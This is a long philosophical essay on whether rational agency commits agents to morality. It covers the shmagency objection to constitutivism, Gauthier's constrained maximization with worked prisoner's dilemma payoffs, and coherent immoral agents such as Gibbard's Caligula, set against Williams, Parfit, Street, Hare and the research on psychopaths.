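He also thinks that Ferrero and Velleman focus too much on showing that the shmagent is inconsistent. A philosopher might publish a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. Publishing it would conflict with her conclusion, but her argument could still be sound, and people who write papers would still have to answer it. Similarly, the shmagent is only a way of stating a problem, and the problem remains even if nobody could consistently be a shmagent.

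According to Leffler, Ferrero accepts some of this. He meant inescapability only to block a challenge from a standpoint outside agency, and he leaves constitutivists free to explain the authority of the norms in some other way. This defence is consistent, but it gives up what made inescapability attractive to constitutivists, who hoped that the planter would be bound to the aim of action because he cannot help acting. On Ferrero's more careful version, inescapability shows only that the planter has no neutral standpoint from which to object.

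### Whether anyone needs a reason to be an agent

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, defends constitutivism without relying on inescapability, because he thinks agency is easy to escape. Korsgaard and Katsafanas say that any attempt to avoid acting is itself an action. Silverstein answers that he also cannot leave his office without first doing something in it, such as standing up, and this does not make his office inescapable.

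Silverstein's own defence depends on a link between having reasons and being able to reason. An agent can sensibly ask whether to stop being an agent, as people do when they consider taking a general anaesthetic, having a third martini or jumping on a grenade to save their friends. Silverstein thinks the aim of action determines the answer, even when the answer is to stop. Suppose the aim were pleasure. People who pursue pleasure too keenly often miss it, so this aim might sometimes give them reason to stop deliberating and go to sleep. It would not lose its authority by doing so, and it would apply to them again when they woke up.

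Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense if it is about someone who is not an agent. Nobody wakes up for a reason, since a sleeper cannot do anything for a reason. Calling what a shmagent does "shmaction" does not help, because one could equally say that rocks perform "ractions", and nobody would then worry about what reasons rocks have for them.

Silverstein's defence rests on the claim that being a reason for action just is being suitably related to the aim of action. If that is right, the aim needs no further source of authority. But the planter's critics might believe that his slaves' suffering is a reason for him to free them, whatever the aim of action is. Silverstein shows that Enoch cannot refute constitutivism merely by inventing the shmagent, but he doesn't show that these critics are wrong about what a reason is.

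Leffler also mentions a reply by Hille Paakkunainen, who argued in 2018 that constitutivists do not need a reason to be an agent. A wall is red because of how its surface reflects light, and nothing else has to be red first. Similarly, facts about agency might make certain considerations into reasons without any prior reason to be an agent. Constitutivists would have to explain such a reason too, so it would not help them. She also thinks it doesn't matter whether a shmagent can ask for one. A being that could think but not act might well wonder whether agents have reason to remain agents.

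This seems right, and it removes step 1 of Enoch's argument as a general rule about reasons. But constitutivists still have to explain why the aim of action produces reasons when the aims of games do not. Paakkunainen imagines a person who makes up a game of stealing food from children and then can't stop playing it. He has no reason to steal the food, however good a move it would be in the game. She accepts that constitutivists must explain what makes agency different, and says they already had to do this before Enoch made his argument.

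### When the aim looks arbitrary to the agent

Velleman thought that his proposed aim, self-understanding, counts in its own favour, because a person who wants to understand himself is easier to understand than one who does not. Bukoski, who criticised both Velleman and Smith, denies that it always does.

A utilitarian thinks that only people's happiness gives anyone a reason to do anything. Velleman agrees that she will ignore other considerations, because it would make no sense for someone like her to take them into account. Suppose she learns about Velleman's theory and asks whether making sense to oneself is a good test of what to do. Since the test is connected to happiness only by accident, the answer that makes most sense for her is that the test is arbitrary. She has then deliberated just as Velleman thinks people should, and has rejected the aim that guided her deliberation.

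Like Enoch's patriot, she now has an aim that she cannot get rid of and does not endorse. This is particularly awkward for Velleman, who agrees with Hume's followers that a person's reasons must connect with something that moves him. Many people who hold this view make an exception for motives that a person disowns, such as a drug addict's unwanted craving. If they are right to do so, the utilitarian's desire for self-understanding gives her no reasons either.

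### Thin aims and rich ones

Evan Tiffany, whose version of the shmagency objection Leffler discusses, thinks that constitutivists use "agency" in two senses. They explain why nobody can escape agency by using a minimal sense, such as being able to act for reasons, but they derive norms from a much richer sense, which may include a commitment to Kant's categorical imperative. The planter cannot avoid being an agent in the minimal sense while he wonders what to do, but he can apparently go his whole life without being one in the richer sense.

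Leffler thinks that Tiffany begs the question against Korsgaard, who does not believe that people could have a lesser kind of agency without the categorical imperative. If Korsgaard is right, anyone who acts for reasons at all has already taken on everything that acting for reasons involves. Tiffany cannot simply assume that this view is false. But Korsgaard still has to argue for it, and some of the beings we can imagine make it hard to believe.

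Leffler imagines Martians who do what they believe will get them what they want, as Hume thought people do. Nothing in their minds resembles a universal law. They are intelligent and well informed, weigh some considerations more heavily than others, reach conclusions about what to do, and can explain themselves. He adds Saturnians, whose minds contain single states that both represent the world and motivate them to act. By Korsgaard's standards, neither group counts as agents. But both seem to have reasons, and they can ask whether they ought to become agents.

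Silverstein's reply about sleepers and rocks does not work here, because the Martians do reason about what to do. A constitutivist could say that the Martians have a different kind of reasons. Leffler answers that we can imagine them as much like us as we please, except that they lack the one feature that supposedly explains our reasons. Eventually, no difference remains that could make their reasons a different kind. The planter is also much like these Martians.

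Smith can handle the Martians better than Korsgaard can. He measures agents against an ideal, whatever they are actually like, so even a Martian's reasons could depend on what an ideal agent would want. Leffler then asks why anyone should listen to an ideal adviser instead of a slightly worse, "shmideal" one. A knife need not be perfectly sharp to cut bread. Similarly, suppose an adviser prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are incoherent, but if she likes spaghetti Bolognese better than all three, they will never affect what she recommends for dinner.

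The planter has two possible advisers. One is ideal by Smith's measure and tells him to free his slaves. The other knows as much and plans as well, but cares only about the planter's own capacities. Smith might say that people want the best advice they can get, and he can call the second adviser less than ideal. But the planter would need a reason to think that this makes the second adviser's advice worse.

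A constitutivist can define the aim of action so weakly that it is very hard to deny that every agent has it. Perhaps every agent tries to do what he takes himself to have some reason to do. The Martians try to do this, and so does the planter, who thinks he has excellent reasons to grow cotton with slaves. If the constitutivist defines the aim strongly enough to condemn slavery, he must say that the planter either lacks it or pursues it badly. The planter can accept either description and still be able to weigh considerations, carry out his plans and explain what he is doing.

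Some aims are neither inescapable nor easy to give up. Michael Bratman defends the norms of planning, such as not making plans that conflict, by pointing to their value for people who want to govern their own lives. Someone who gave up these norms would also lose the ability to finish long projects or work with others, and hardly anyone is willing to lose that. Bratman therefore does not need to show that planning is inescapable. But these norms do not rule out immoral plans, since the slaveholding planter already plans his year carefully, and his plans include a patrol to catch anyone who runs away.

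## Whether self-interest alone gives reason to be moral

David Gauthier assumed less about agents than the constitutivists did. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he supposed only that agents try to get as much as they can of what they want. They can want anything and need not care about one another. He argued that even these agents have reason to accept moral limits on how they pursue their ends. The obvious difficulty is that they can sometimes get more of what they want by cheating.

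### The Fool and the knave

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a character he calls the Fool, who reasons that since each man has to look after himself, he may keep or break his agreements as it suits him. The Fool does not deny that breaking them is unjust, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially if it wins a man so much power that he no longer has to fear anyone.

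Hobbes argued that nobody can survive alone where everyone is at war, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his word shows his allies that he thinks it reasonable to deceive them. They will keep him only by mistake, which he can't reasonably count on. If he prospers anyway, he was lucky, and breaking his word was still reckless. This is a good answer to someone who betrays his allies openly, but someone who cheats in secret gives them no sign that he is willing to deceive them.

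David Hume's "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but he cheats when he can profit without much damage to the society he lives in. In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied such a man. He noted that knaves often give in to one temptation too many and lose their reputations, but he relied mainly on the peace of mind that honest people enjoy, which he thought worth far more than the "worthless toys and gewgaws" that a knave acquires. That peace of mind gives honest people a reason to be honest, but a knave with an untroubled conscience has no such reason. Because Hume denied that reason sets ends, he could not call the knave irrational for lacking it.

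### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Rose has a sack of wool and Bill has a sack of grain. Each prefers the other's sack to their own, but would most like to have both. They agree to swap by sending their sacks by carrier on the same morning, so neither can wait to see what the other does. They will never deal with each other again, and no court will hear a complaint. The table scores each person's result from 0, for ending up with nothing, to 1, for ending up with both sacks.

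| | Bill sends his grain | Bill keeps his grain |
|---|---|---|
| Rose sends her wool | Rose 2/3, Bill 2/3 | Rose 0, Bill 1 |
| Rose keeps her wool | Rose 1, Bill 0 | Rose 1/3, Bill 1/3 |

If Bill sends his grain, Rose gets 1 by keeping her wool and 2/3 by sending it. If he keeps his grain, she gets 1/3 by keeping her wool and nothing by sending it. So she does better by keeping her wool whatever he does, and he can reason the same way about his grain. If both keep their goods, each gets 1/3 instead of the 2/3 each would get if both sent them.

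Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two accomplices to inform on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version in which Bill and Rose exchange caps, and suggests that every market must overcome or avoid the dilemma. Gauthier thought people need moral constraints largely because working together so often puts them in this position.

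### Two dispositions

Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximizer* always does whatever will get him the most, given what he expects others to do, so he keeps his sack. A *constrained maximizer* does her part in a joint plan if she expects the others to do theirs and if the result would be nearly fair and nearly optimal. (A result is optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.) If she expects the others to cheat, she acts as a straightforward maximizer would.

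Some game theorists think that rational players, by definition, cannot cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because they take the payoffs to represent what each player would choose in the game. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, takes the payoffs to represent only what each player would choose if the outcome depended on that player alone. This leaves open whether two rational players would cooperate.

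Which kind of person Rose should be depends on whether people can tell the two kinds apart. If nobody could, a straightforward maximizer would do better, because he could cheat anyone who was willing to cooperate. A constrained maximizer cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate, so if everyone's character were completely visible, she would get 2/3 with her own kind and 1/3 with everyone else. A straightforward maximizer would always get 1/3, because nobody would trust him.

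Real people fall somewhere in between. Gauthier called them *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their characters better than by guessing but not with certainty. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, reports his calculation for this case. Let u″ be the score when both cooperate (2/3 in the example) and u′ the score when neither does (1/3). The calculation also needs three probabilities:

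- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one will recognise her and fool her.
- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Both kinds get u′ when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximizer gains a further u″ − u′ when she meets another of her kind and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. She loses u′ when a straightforward maximizer fools her, which has probability (1 − r)q. She can therefore expect:

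u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u′ when he meets a constrained maximizer and fools her, which has probability rq. He can expect:

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Her expectation is higher than his if and only if:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

The left side compares how often cooperators find each other with how often cheats fool them. The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating a cooperator with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the risk of meeting a cheat, and it grows as cooperators become rarer.

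In the example, the first term is 2. If half the population is constrained, the second term is 1, so constraint serves an agent's interest only if cooperators recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If one person in ten is constrained, the second term is 9 and the threshold rises to 11. Even if cooperators always recognised each other, constraint would then serve an agent's interest only if cheats fooled them less than one time in eleven.

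Suppose that cooperators find each other 80 per cent of the time and cheats fool them 20 per cent of the time, a ratio of 4 to 1. When half the population is constrained, Rose can expect about 0.43 by being constrained and 0.40 by being straightforward. When only one person in ten is constrained, she can expect 0.30 by being constrained and 0.35 by being straightforward. Constraint then leaves her worse off than if nobody ever cooperated.

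Gauthier's argument starts from an assumption that is true of almost everyone, but its conclusion applies only to people who are hard to fool and live among others who are fairly honest. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds that the argument may work only for one person entering a population that simply follows rules, and not for rational agents who are all choosing their dispositions. If they are all choosing, the share of cooperators depends on what they choose. With the figures above, constraint benefits an agent only when more than a third of the population is constrained, so nobody would gain by being the first to adopt it.

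### Whether a good disposition makes its acts rational

Suppose the odds do favour constraint, and Rose becomes a constrained maximizer. Bill can see this, so he sends his grain. Rose would still get more by keeping her wool. Hobbes would have told her that a cheat cannot reasonably expect to gain. Gauthier admitted that she might gain and might know it, but he thought she should send the wool anyway. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the disposition because it serves one's interests best, and rational to act on it once one has it.

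Critics attack the second step. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that a disposition can be worth having even though acting on it is irrational. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. The first has a bomb and tries to enslave the second by threatening to blow them both up. The second makes himself disposed to ignore all threats, because he expects this to keep him free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut.

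Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the man to refuse, since he had good reason to become someone who ignores threats. Gauthier later added the condition that the man must still have reason to believe that becoming such a person made his life go better. But suppose the man would have died years ago if he had not learned to ignore threats. Then the disposition has done him more good than harm, even if it now kills him, so Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should die for a coconut.

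Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it benefits the agent. The man on the island could then rationally hand over the coconut, but Rose could also rationally keep her wool. Being trustworthy helped her while Bill was deciding whether to deal with her, but it does nothing for her once his grain is on its way. The change therefore removes Gauthier's reason for keeping promises.

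In a debate with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier also argued that a person who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit replies that the policy's success depends on the disposition to perform those actions, not on the actions themselves. Bill sends his grain because he sees that Rose is disposed to send her wool, and her actually sending it is a drawback of having that disposition. People can consistently accept a policy and regret its drawbacks.

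Parfit also describes a man who sensibly takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber will see no point in threatening him. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This achieves nothing, since the robber saw him take the drug and needs no further proof of his insanity. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it results from a disposition that is worth having.

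In his early work, Gauthier argued that people who accept the standard theory of rationality, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent, would do better to accept his instead. By the standard theory, it is therefore rational to believe Gauthier's. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, it does not matter what is rational according to it.

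Parfit's objections allow that Rose may still have reason to become a person who keeps her promises without recalculating. If she succeeds, she will send the wool whether or not doing so is rational. That might be enough for someone who wanted to know how to raise children. But the knave asks what reason he has to keep a promise *now*, when he could profit by breaking it, and self-interest does not give him one.

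Gauthier later changed his account of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, his 2013 paper replaced maximizers with agents who seek an optimal result. For each such result, they work out what each person gains as a proportion of the most that person could have gained from cooperating, and they choose the result whose smallest proportion is largest. Rose and Bill would exchange their sacks if they reasoned this way. But someone can take the means to his ends and keep his beliefs and intentions consistent without reasoning this way, as the knave does. In the new account, Gauthier gives up a starting assumption that he had shared with the knave. The encyclopedia reports a similar complaint by Michael Moehler, who thinks constrained maximization already moralised practical reason.

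### The good mimic

A knave who only seemed trustworthy would do better than either Rose or an obvious cheat, since people would deal with him and he could break his promises whenever he stood to gain. Gauthier answered that people are too translucent to sustain this deception. His formula allows for some successful deception, but it assumes the same success rate for everyone, and some people lie much better than others. If half the population is constrained and the other figures are as before, a liar who can fool cooperators more than three times in ten does better by cheating them than by cooperating.

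Gauthier also thought that cooperators should learn to detect insincerity, and that failing to do so is what is really irrational. Better detection would make lying harder, but it would also give liars a reason to become better at it.

Some evidence suggests that people expect others to detect their intentions. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) shows that many patterns in how people play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games make sense if a player believes that others may notice when he decides to cheat, for example by sensing his guilt. This supports Gauthier's argument about ordinary people, but not about the knave, who has no guilt to sense.

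Parfit notes that Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive one another, but said that the benefits of promising sincerely would probably still outweigh the disadvantages. But if insincere promises work just as well, it is hard to see what those benefits are. Gauthier could mention peace of mind, as Hume did, but then he would have no more to say to the knave than Hume had.

### People with nothing to offer

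Gauthier's norms have moral content because they require people to keep agreements and accept fair terms, even when they could get more by cheating. To decide what is fair, he imagined a bargain in which each person gives up part of the most they could have hoped for, and the largest proportional sacrifice is as small as possible. He also held that nobody may enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off.

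But the bargain includes only people whom the others gain from including. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those it may exclude. Defenders have tried to include some of them. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people could contribute if others accommodated them, and that everyone has reason to buy insurance against needing care. However, people who know they are healthy would not agree to pay the same premiums as people who already need care. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that even people who depend wholly on others can contribute by trusting them, because trust makes cooperation easier.

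Andrew Cohen suggests that people could protect animals through agreements with each other. For example, Bob might refuse to deal with Jane unless she agrees to treat his dog as having moral standing of its own. That would protect the dog, but not a stray that nobody bargains for.

Slaves can contribute, but the planter already takes their work by force. If he offered to stop whipping them in return for the same work at the same rations, both sides would gain, since he would save the overseer's wages and they would escape the beatings. But once the threat was gone, they would have no reason to keep the agreement. Gauthier's constrained maximizers cooperate only on terms that are nearly fair, because others would exploit anyone known to accept less. He also ruled out advantages gained by making others worse off, because people will not willingly keep a bargain that rests on coercion. The planter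 therefore has good reason not to make this offer, but he has no reason to make a fairer one if he gets more by continuing to use force.

Nicholas Southwood objects that Gauthier's theory gives a wrongdoer no reason to feel guilty, only a reason to be angry with himself for acting irrationally. According to the encyclopedia's reply, the bargain already takes other people's concerns into account, and Gauthier expected people who lived by its terms to develop a moral character. This may be true of Rose and Bill, but the bargain takes account of a person's concerns only if that person has something to offer or withhold. It therefore resembles a truce more than a morality that protects people for their own sake.

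Self-interested cooperation can even help some people oppress others. Suppose slaveholding planters agree to return one another's runaways. Each would profit by secretly hiring the runaways who reach his land, but they would all lose if everyone did so. A constrained maximizer who thought only of the other planters would send the runaways back. The philosopher Charles Mills argued that white people have had an actual contract, often unspoken, to maintain their supremacy. The encyclopedia replies that Gauthier's kind of theory shows such contracts to be irrational, because they exclude people who could cooperate to everyone's benefit. But a planter who earns more from slaves than he would from free workers has no self-interested reason to include them.

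## Whether a perfectly coherent agent could be immoral

An argument that every rational agent is committed to morality fails if even one possible rational agent is not. The slave-owning planter may be one, but he also has children, neighbours and opinions about honour, and a critic might find something among these that conflicts with slavery. Philosophers have therefore invented characters with fewer attachments and values.

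### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

The best-known example of a coherent but immoral agent is Caligula in Allan Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. Caligula's only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is ideally coherent and makes no mistakes of logic or fact. He eats and sleeps to keep up his strength, keeps his word to allies while he needs them, and will spare a prisoner today if that lets him hurt two tomorrow.

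In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that he will be the one in agony and has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

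Most people find him irrational, although he is not immoral, has no false beliefs, and breaks no obvious rule of logic. If they are right, rationality requires more than coherence, and Caligula might violate that extra requirement too.

Sharon Street resisted this conclusion in a paper defending the man, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports one of her points. If his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict, with the earlier ones arranging for the Tuesday self to suffer. People may be reacting to that conflict, which is a kind of incoherence over time. Supposing that he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday would remove the conflict, but then he hardly seems to be in agony, and his choice no longer looks so mad.

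Another explanation is that a man who disregards pain on certain days is irrational because he draws an arbitrary line, since the day of the week makes no difference to how pain feels. This seems right, but it does not show that Caligula is irrational, because his aim is simpler than most people's. He distinguishes only between himself and everyone else, and he would not need that distinction if he wanted to suffer too.

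### What the axioms of preference demand

Decision theory gives the most exact account of coherent preference. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for preferences among gambles whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. The table lists the usual four axioms, and its last column shows what happens when an agent who obeys them reverses all his preferences.

| Axiom | What it requires | After the reversal |
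|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two gambles, he prefers one or is indifferent between them. | He still ranks every pair, the other way round. |
| Transitivity | If he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C. | He prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A. |
| Continuity | If he prefers A to B and B to C, he is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C. | B is still in the middle, and the same gamble still matches it. |
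| Independence | If he prefers A to B, he prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided the two gambles are otherwise alike. | He prefers B to A, and a chance of B to the same chance of A. |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys these axioms chooses as if he gave each outcome a number, its utility, and preferred the gamble with the highest expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

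Suppose a function u gives an agent's utilities. If all his preferences are reversed, his utility function becomes −u. The expected value of −u is minus the expected value of u, so he now ranks lowest the gamble he used to rank highest. He still obeys every axiom, as the table shows. So for any coherent, morally perfect agent, there is an equally coherent agent with the opposite preferences.

Suppose there are ten prisoners. Caligula's utility is the number who suffer, and that of his opposite, Clara, is minus that number. They compare two gambles:

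| | Caligula | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Four prisoners suffer for certain | 4 | −4 |
| A coin toss: ten suffer, or none | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | ½ × (−10) + ½ × 0 = −5 |

Caligula prefers the coin toss and Clara prefers the certainty. Suppose there is an even chance that a pardon will arrive first, in which case nobody suffers. This halves the figures for the certainty and the coin toss, to 2 and 2.5 for Caligula and −2 and −2.5 for Clara, so neither changes their mind, as independence requires. If the chance that all ten suffer were 40 per cent instead of 50, both would be indifferent between the gamble and the certainty that four suffer.

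The usual argument for obeying the axioms of coherence applies equally to moral and immoral agents. A person whose preferences run in a circle will pay a little to exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and finish where he started with less money. Caligula has a reason to avoid this, because he would have less to spend on torture.

### Which outcomes count as different

John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the axioms constrain nothing until someone says which outcomes count as different. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome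 from staying at home after turning down the mountains, since only the second is cowardly. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences no longer form a circle.

Maurice's defence is reasonable, but if everyone may divide outcomes as finely as they like, nobody will violate transitivity. Broome's solution is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the colour of the travel agent's tie is not. So the axioms constrain preferences only when combined with some judgments about what it is rational to care about.

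A follower of Hume might let Maurice's own preferences decide which outcomes count as different. But then Maurice needs a preference between the two ways of staying at home. Nobody could offer him that choice, because each outcome includes what he turned down, so it is hard to say what it would mean for him to have this preference.

If Broome is right, even the formal theory of rationality relies on a few substantive norms, so Hume's followers cannot reject a norm against cruelty merely because it is substantive. But the norms Broome needs are requirements to be indifferent between certain options. They may rule out the preferences of the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays, since the day of the week seems unable to justify preferring one pain to another. Caligula's preference for more suffering survives these norms because the number of people who suffer is an excellent ground for a preference.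 His critics need a further norm that people should prefer less suffering to more, and the axioms do not depend on one.

### Whether Caligula has a reason to stop

Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from his existing motives. These include loyalties and projects as well as desires. Williams allowed deliberation to correct false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. According to the philosopher Chris Zarpentine, Williams required a fully rational agent to have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly.

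Williams called a reason external if it was supposed to hold whatever the person's motives. In his example, from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's father insists that Owen has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argued roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, it must be possible for him to act for that reason.
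2. He can act for it only if it comes to move him.
3. If it comes to move him through sound deliberation from his existing motives, the reason was internal all along.
4. If it moves him in some other way, such as a conversion, this does not show that he was failing to deliberate correctly before.

Caligula meets the three conditions, and no deliberation from his one aim would lead him to mercy, so on this view he has no reason to stop. Williams thought we could still criticize people like him harshly. He said that we can call a man selfish or brutal for treating his wife badly without claiming that the man has a reason to be nicer.

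Street thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's value judgments and the facts, so she accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. Many philosophers think this is enough to reject her view. She can reply that everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him, which depend on their values and not on his.

Parfit used the same kind of case against Williams in *On What Matters* (2011). If reasons depend on motives, as Williams held, a person who still had no desire to avoid future agony after careful and informed deliberation would have no reason to avoid it. Parfit found this incredible. On his view, the agony itself gives the person a reason to avoid it, and the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays fails to respond to that reason. The argument is quite persuasive about a person's own pain. To apply it to Caligula, Parfit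 needs the further claim that other people's agony gives Caligula a reason, which Sidgwick's egoist would deny.

Street answers that if there were truths about reasons independent of anyone's values, we would probably be as bad at recognising them as Caligula is. The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) objects that this treats every possible set of values as equally likely to be correct, like the tickets in a lottery. We know that each ticket has the same chance because we know how a lottery works, but we have no such knowledge about values. If this is right, Parfit can go on trusting his judgment that agony is bad, but Caligula can trust his own judgment for the same reason.

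T. M. Scanlon agrees with Parfit that Caligula ignores real reasons, but he uses "irrational" more narrowly. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he reserves the word for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgments, such as someone who judges that he has a decisive reason to stop and carries on anyway. Caligula has no such conflict, so he is mistaken but not irrational. Parfit and Scanlon disagree with Street about what reasons Caligula has, but they accept that he is consistent, so their view does not help show that he is committed to morality.

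Michael Smith, as Zarpentine reports, instead accuses the rational amoralist of intellectual arrogance. The amoralist sticks to his opinion of what fully rational creatures would want, although nearly everyone disagrees and he cannot say why his opinion should count for more. The charge may count against a planter who thinks he sees the truth about slavery more clearly than the abolitionists do. But Caligula need not have any opinion about what other rational creatures would want.

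Among these philosophers, only Korsgaard would say that Gibbard's agent merely appears coherent, because she thinks that anyone who values anything must value humanity in everyone. If her argument succeeds, such an agent could not exist.

### Whether describing him shows that he is possible

A description can sound consistent and still contain a contradiction. "The village barber shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and nobody else" seems to describe an ordinary man, but if he lives in the village, he shaves himself if and only if he does not. Korsgaard could say that Caligula's description also contains a contradiction, and our being able to imagine him would not prove her wrong.

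The argument from −u proves that if Clara's preferences obey the axioms, so do his. He also passes the coherence test that requires a possible world in which all his beliefs are true and all his intentions succeed, although that world would be horrible. It remains open whether reason has some further requirement that he violates, and whether a mind could have such preferences at all.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe thought that if a man says he wants a saucer of mud for no further purpose, and cannot say what is desirable about having one, we cannot understand him as wanting it. This is a problem for some of the other coherent eccentrics Street discusses, such as a man who lives to count blades of grass. It is less of a problem for Caligula, because nearly everyone knows what it is like to want an enemy to suffer. It is bizarre that he wants this for everybody and without a grudge.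 But people who lived with him could easily predict his behaviour from his aim, and it is hard to see what else they would need to attribute the aim to him.

Someone who denies that Caligula could be perfectly coherent needs to name a requirement that he violates, and to show that it binds him without assuming that other people's suffering matters.

### Hare's argument from moral language

R. M. Hare thought he had found such a requirement in the logic of words like "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he held that moral judgments are *universalizable*, so a moral rule may not contain names or descriptions that pick out a particular individual. He also held that they are *prescriptive*, meaning that they entail imperatives, so someone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something thereby tells himself to do it.

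In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagined that A owes money to B, that B owes money to C, and that the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. B wonders whether he ought to have A locked up:

1. Suppose B judges "I ought to put A in prison, because A will not pay."
2. By universalizability, he must also judge that anyone in his position ought to do this to such a debtor.
3. C is in that position, and B is such a debtor. So B must judge that C ought to put him in prison.
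4. By prescriptivity, this entails "Let C put me in prison."
5. B does not want to go to prison and will not accept this.
6. So he cannot sincerely make the first judgment.

Even if B owed nobody anything, he would still have to consider what he would prescribe for a case in which he did. This is more demanding than "Treat like cases alike", because B must be willing for others to do to him what he wants to do to A.

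The argument fails if B *is* willing. Hare called such people fanatics, and his example was a Nazi who sincerely says that he should die too if he turns out to be a Jew. The planter may be one, since he accepts that he would have been a slave if his mother had been. Caligula certainly seems to be one. The universal form of his principle is that everyone ought to make others suffer as much as possible. If people obeyed it, they would torture him too, but it would cause so much more suffering among everyone else that he would gladly prescribe it.

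In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that a person cannot fully know what someone else's suffering is like without acquiring an equally strong preference not to suffer like that if he were in the other's place. A fanatic who faced the facts would therefore have to weigh his victims' preferences as if they were his own. But a skilled torturer has to know very well what hurts, and this knowledge need not make him care about an imaginary case in which he is the victim. Hare could say that such a torturer does not *fully* know what the suffering is like, but then full knowledge includes a kind of sympathy, and a person can lack that sympathy without making an error of logic.

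The amoralist escapes Hare's argument more easily, by not making moral judgments. Even if Hare was right about the word "ought", B can put A in prison without saying that he ought to, and Caligula could do everything he wants to do without using the word. Hare accepted that the amoralist makes no logical error, and instead offered prudential reasons for living by moral principles. Some philosophers also doubt Hare's premises. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1957 that many moral judgments are neither universalizable nor, in Hare's sense, prescriptive.

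### Psychopaths

An actual coherent immoralist would prove that one is possible, and psychopaths are the usual candidates. They often harm others without remorse, although their reasoning seems normal and they can state the rules they break. Shaun Nichols argued that they threaten moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, because a defect of emotion seems to explain their behaviour better than a defect of reasoning does.

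Much of the evidence comes from a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel designed for children. By the age of four, most children think that if the teacher allowed it, talking in class would be all right but hitting another child would still be wrong. Psychologists call hitting a moral offence and talking in class a conventional one.

In 1995, R. James Blair gave a version of this task to 10 psychopathic and 10 non-psychopathic offenders. All were in prison, had normal intelligence, and had faced charges of murder or manslaughter. He asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was, and whether it would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it. The non-psychopaths distinguished moral from conventional offences much as other adults do, but the psychopaths did not.

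Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts, in which case they do not understand morality well enough to count as amoralists. But Neil Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the psychopaths Blair tested made an unexpected mistake. They said that *every* offence would still be wrong even if the authorities permitted it, whereas someone who thought of morality as a set of local rules should have said that hitting is fine when permitted. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed, in the hope of an early release. If so, their answers may be poor evidence of what they understood.

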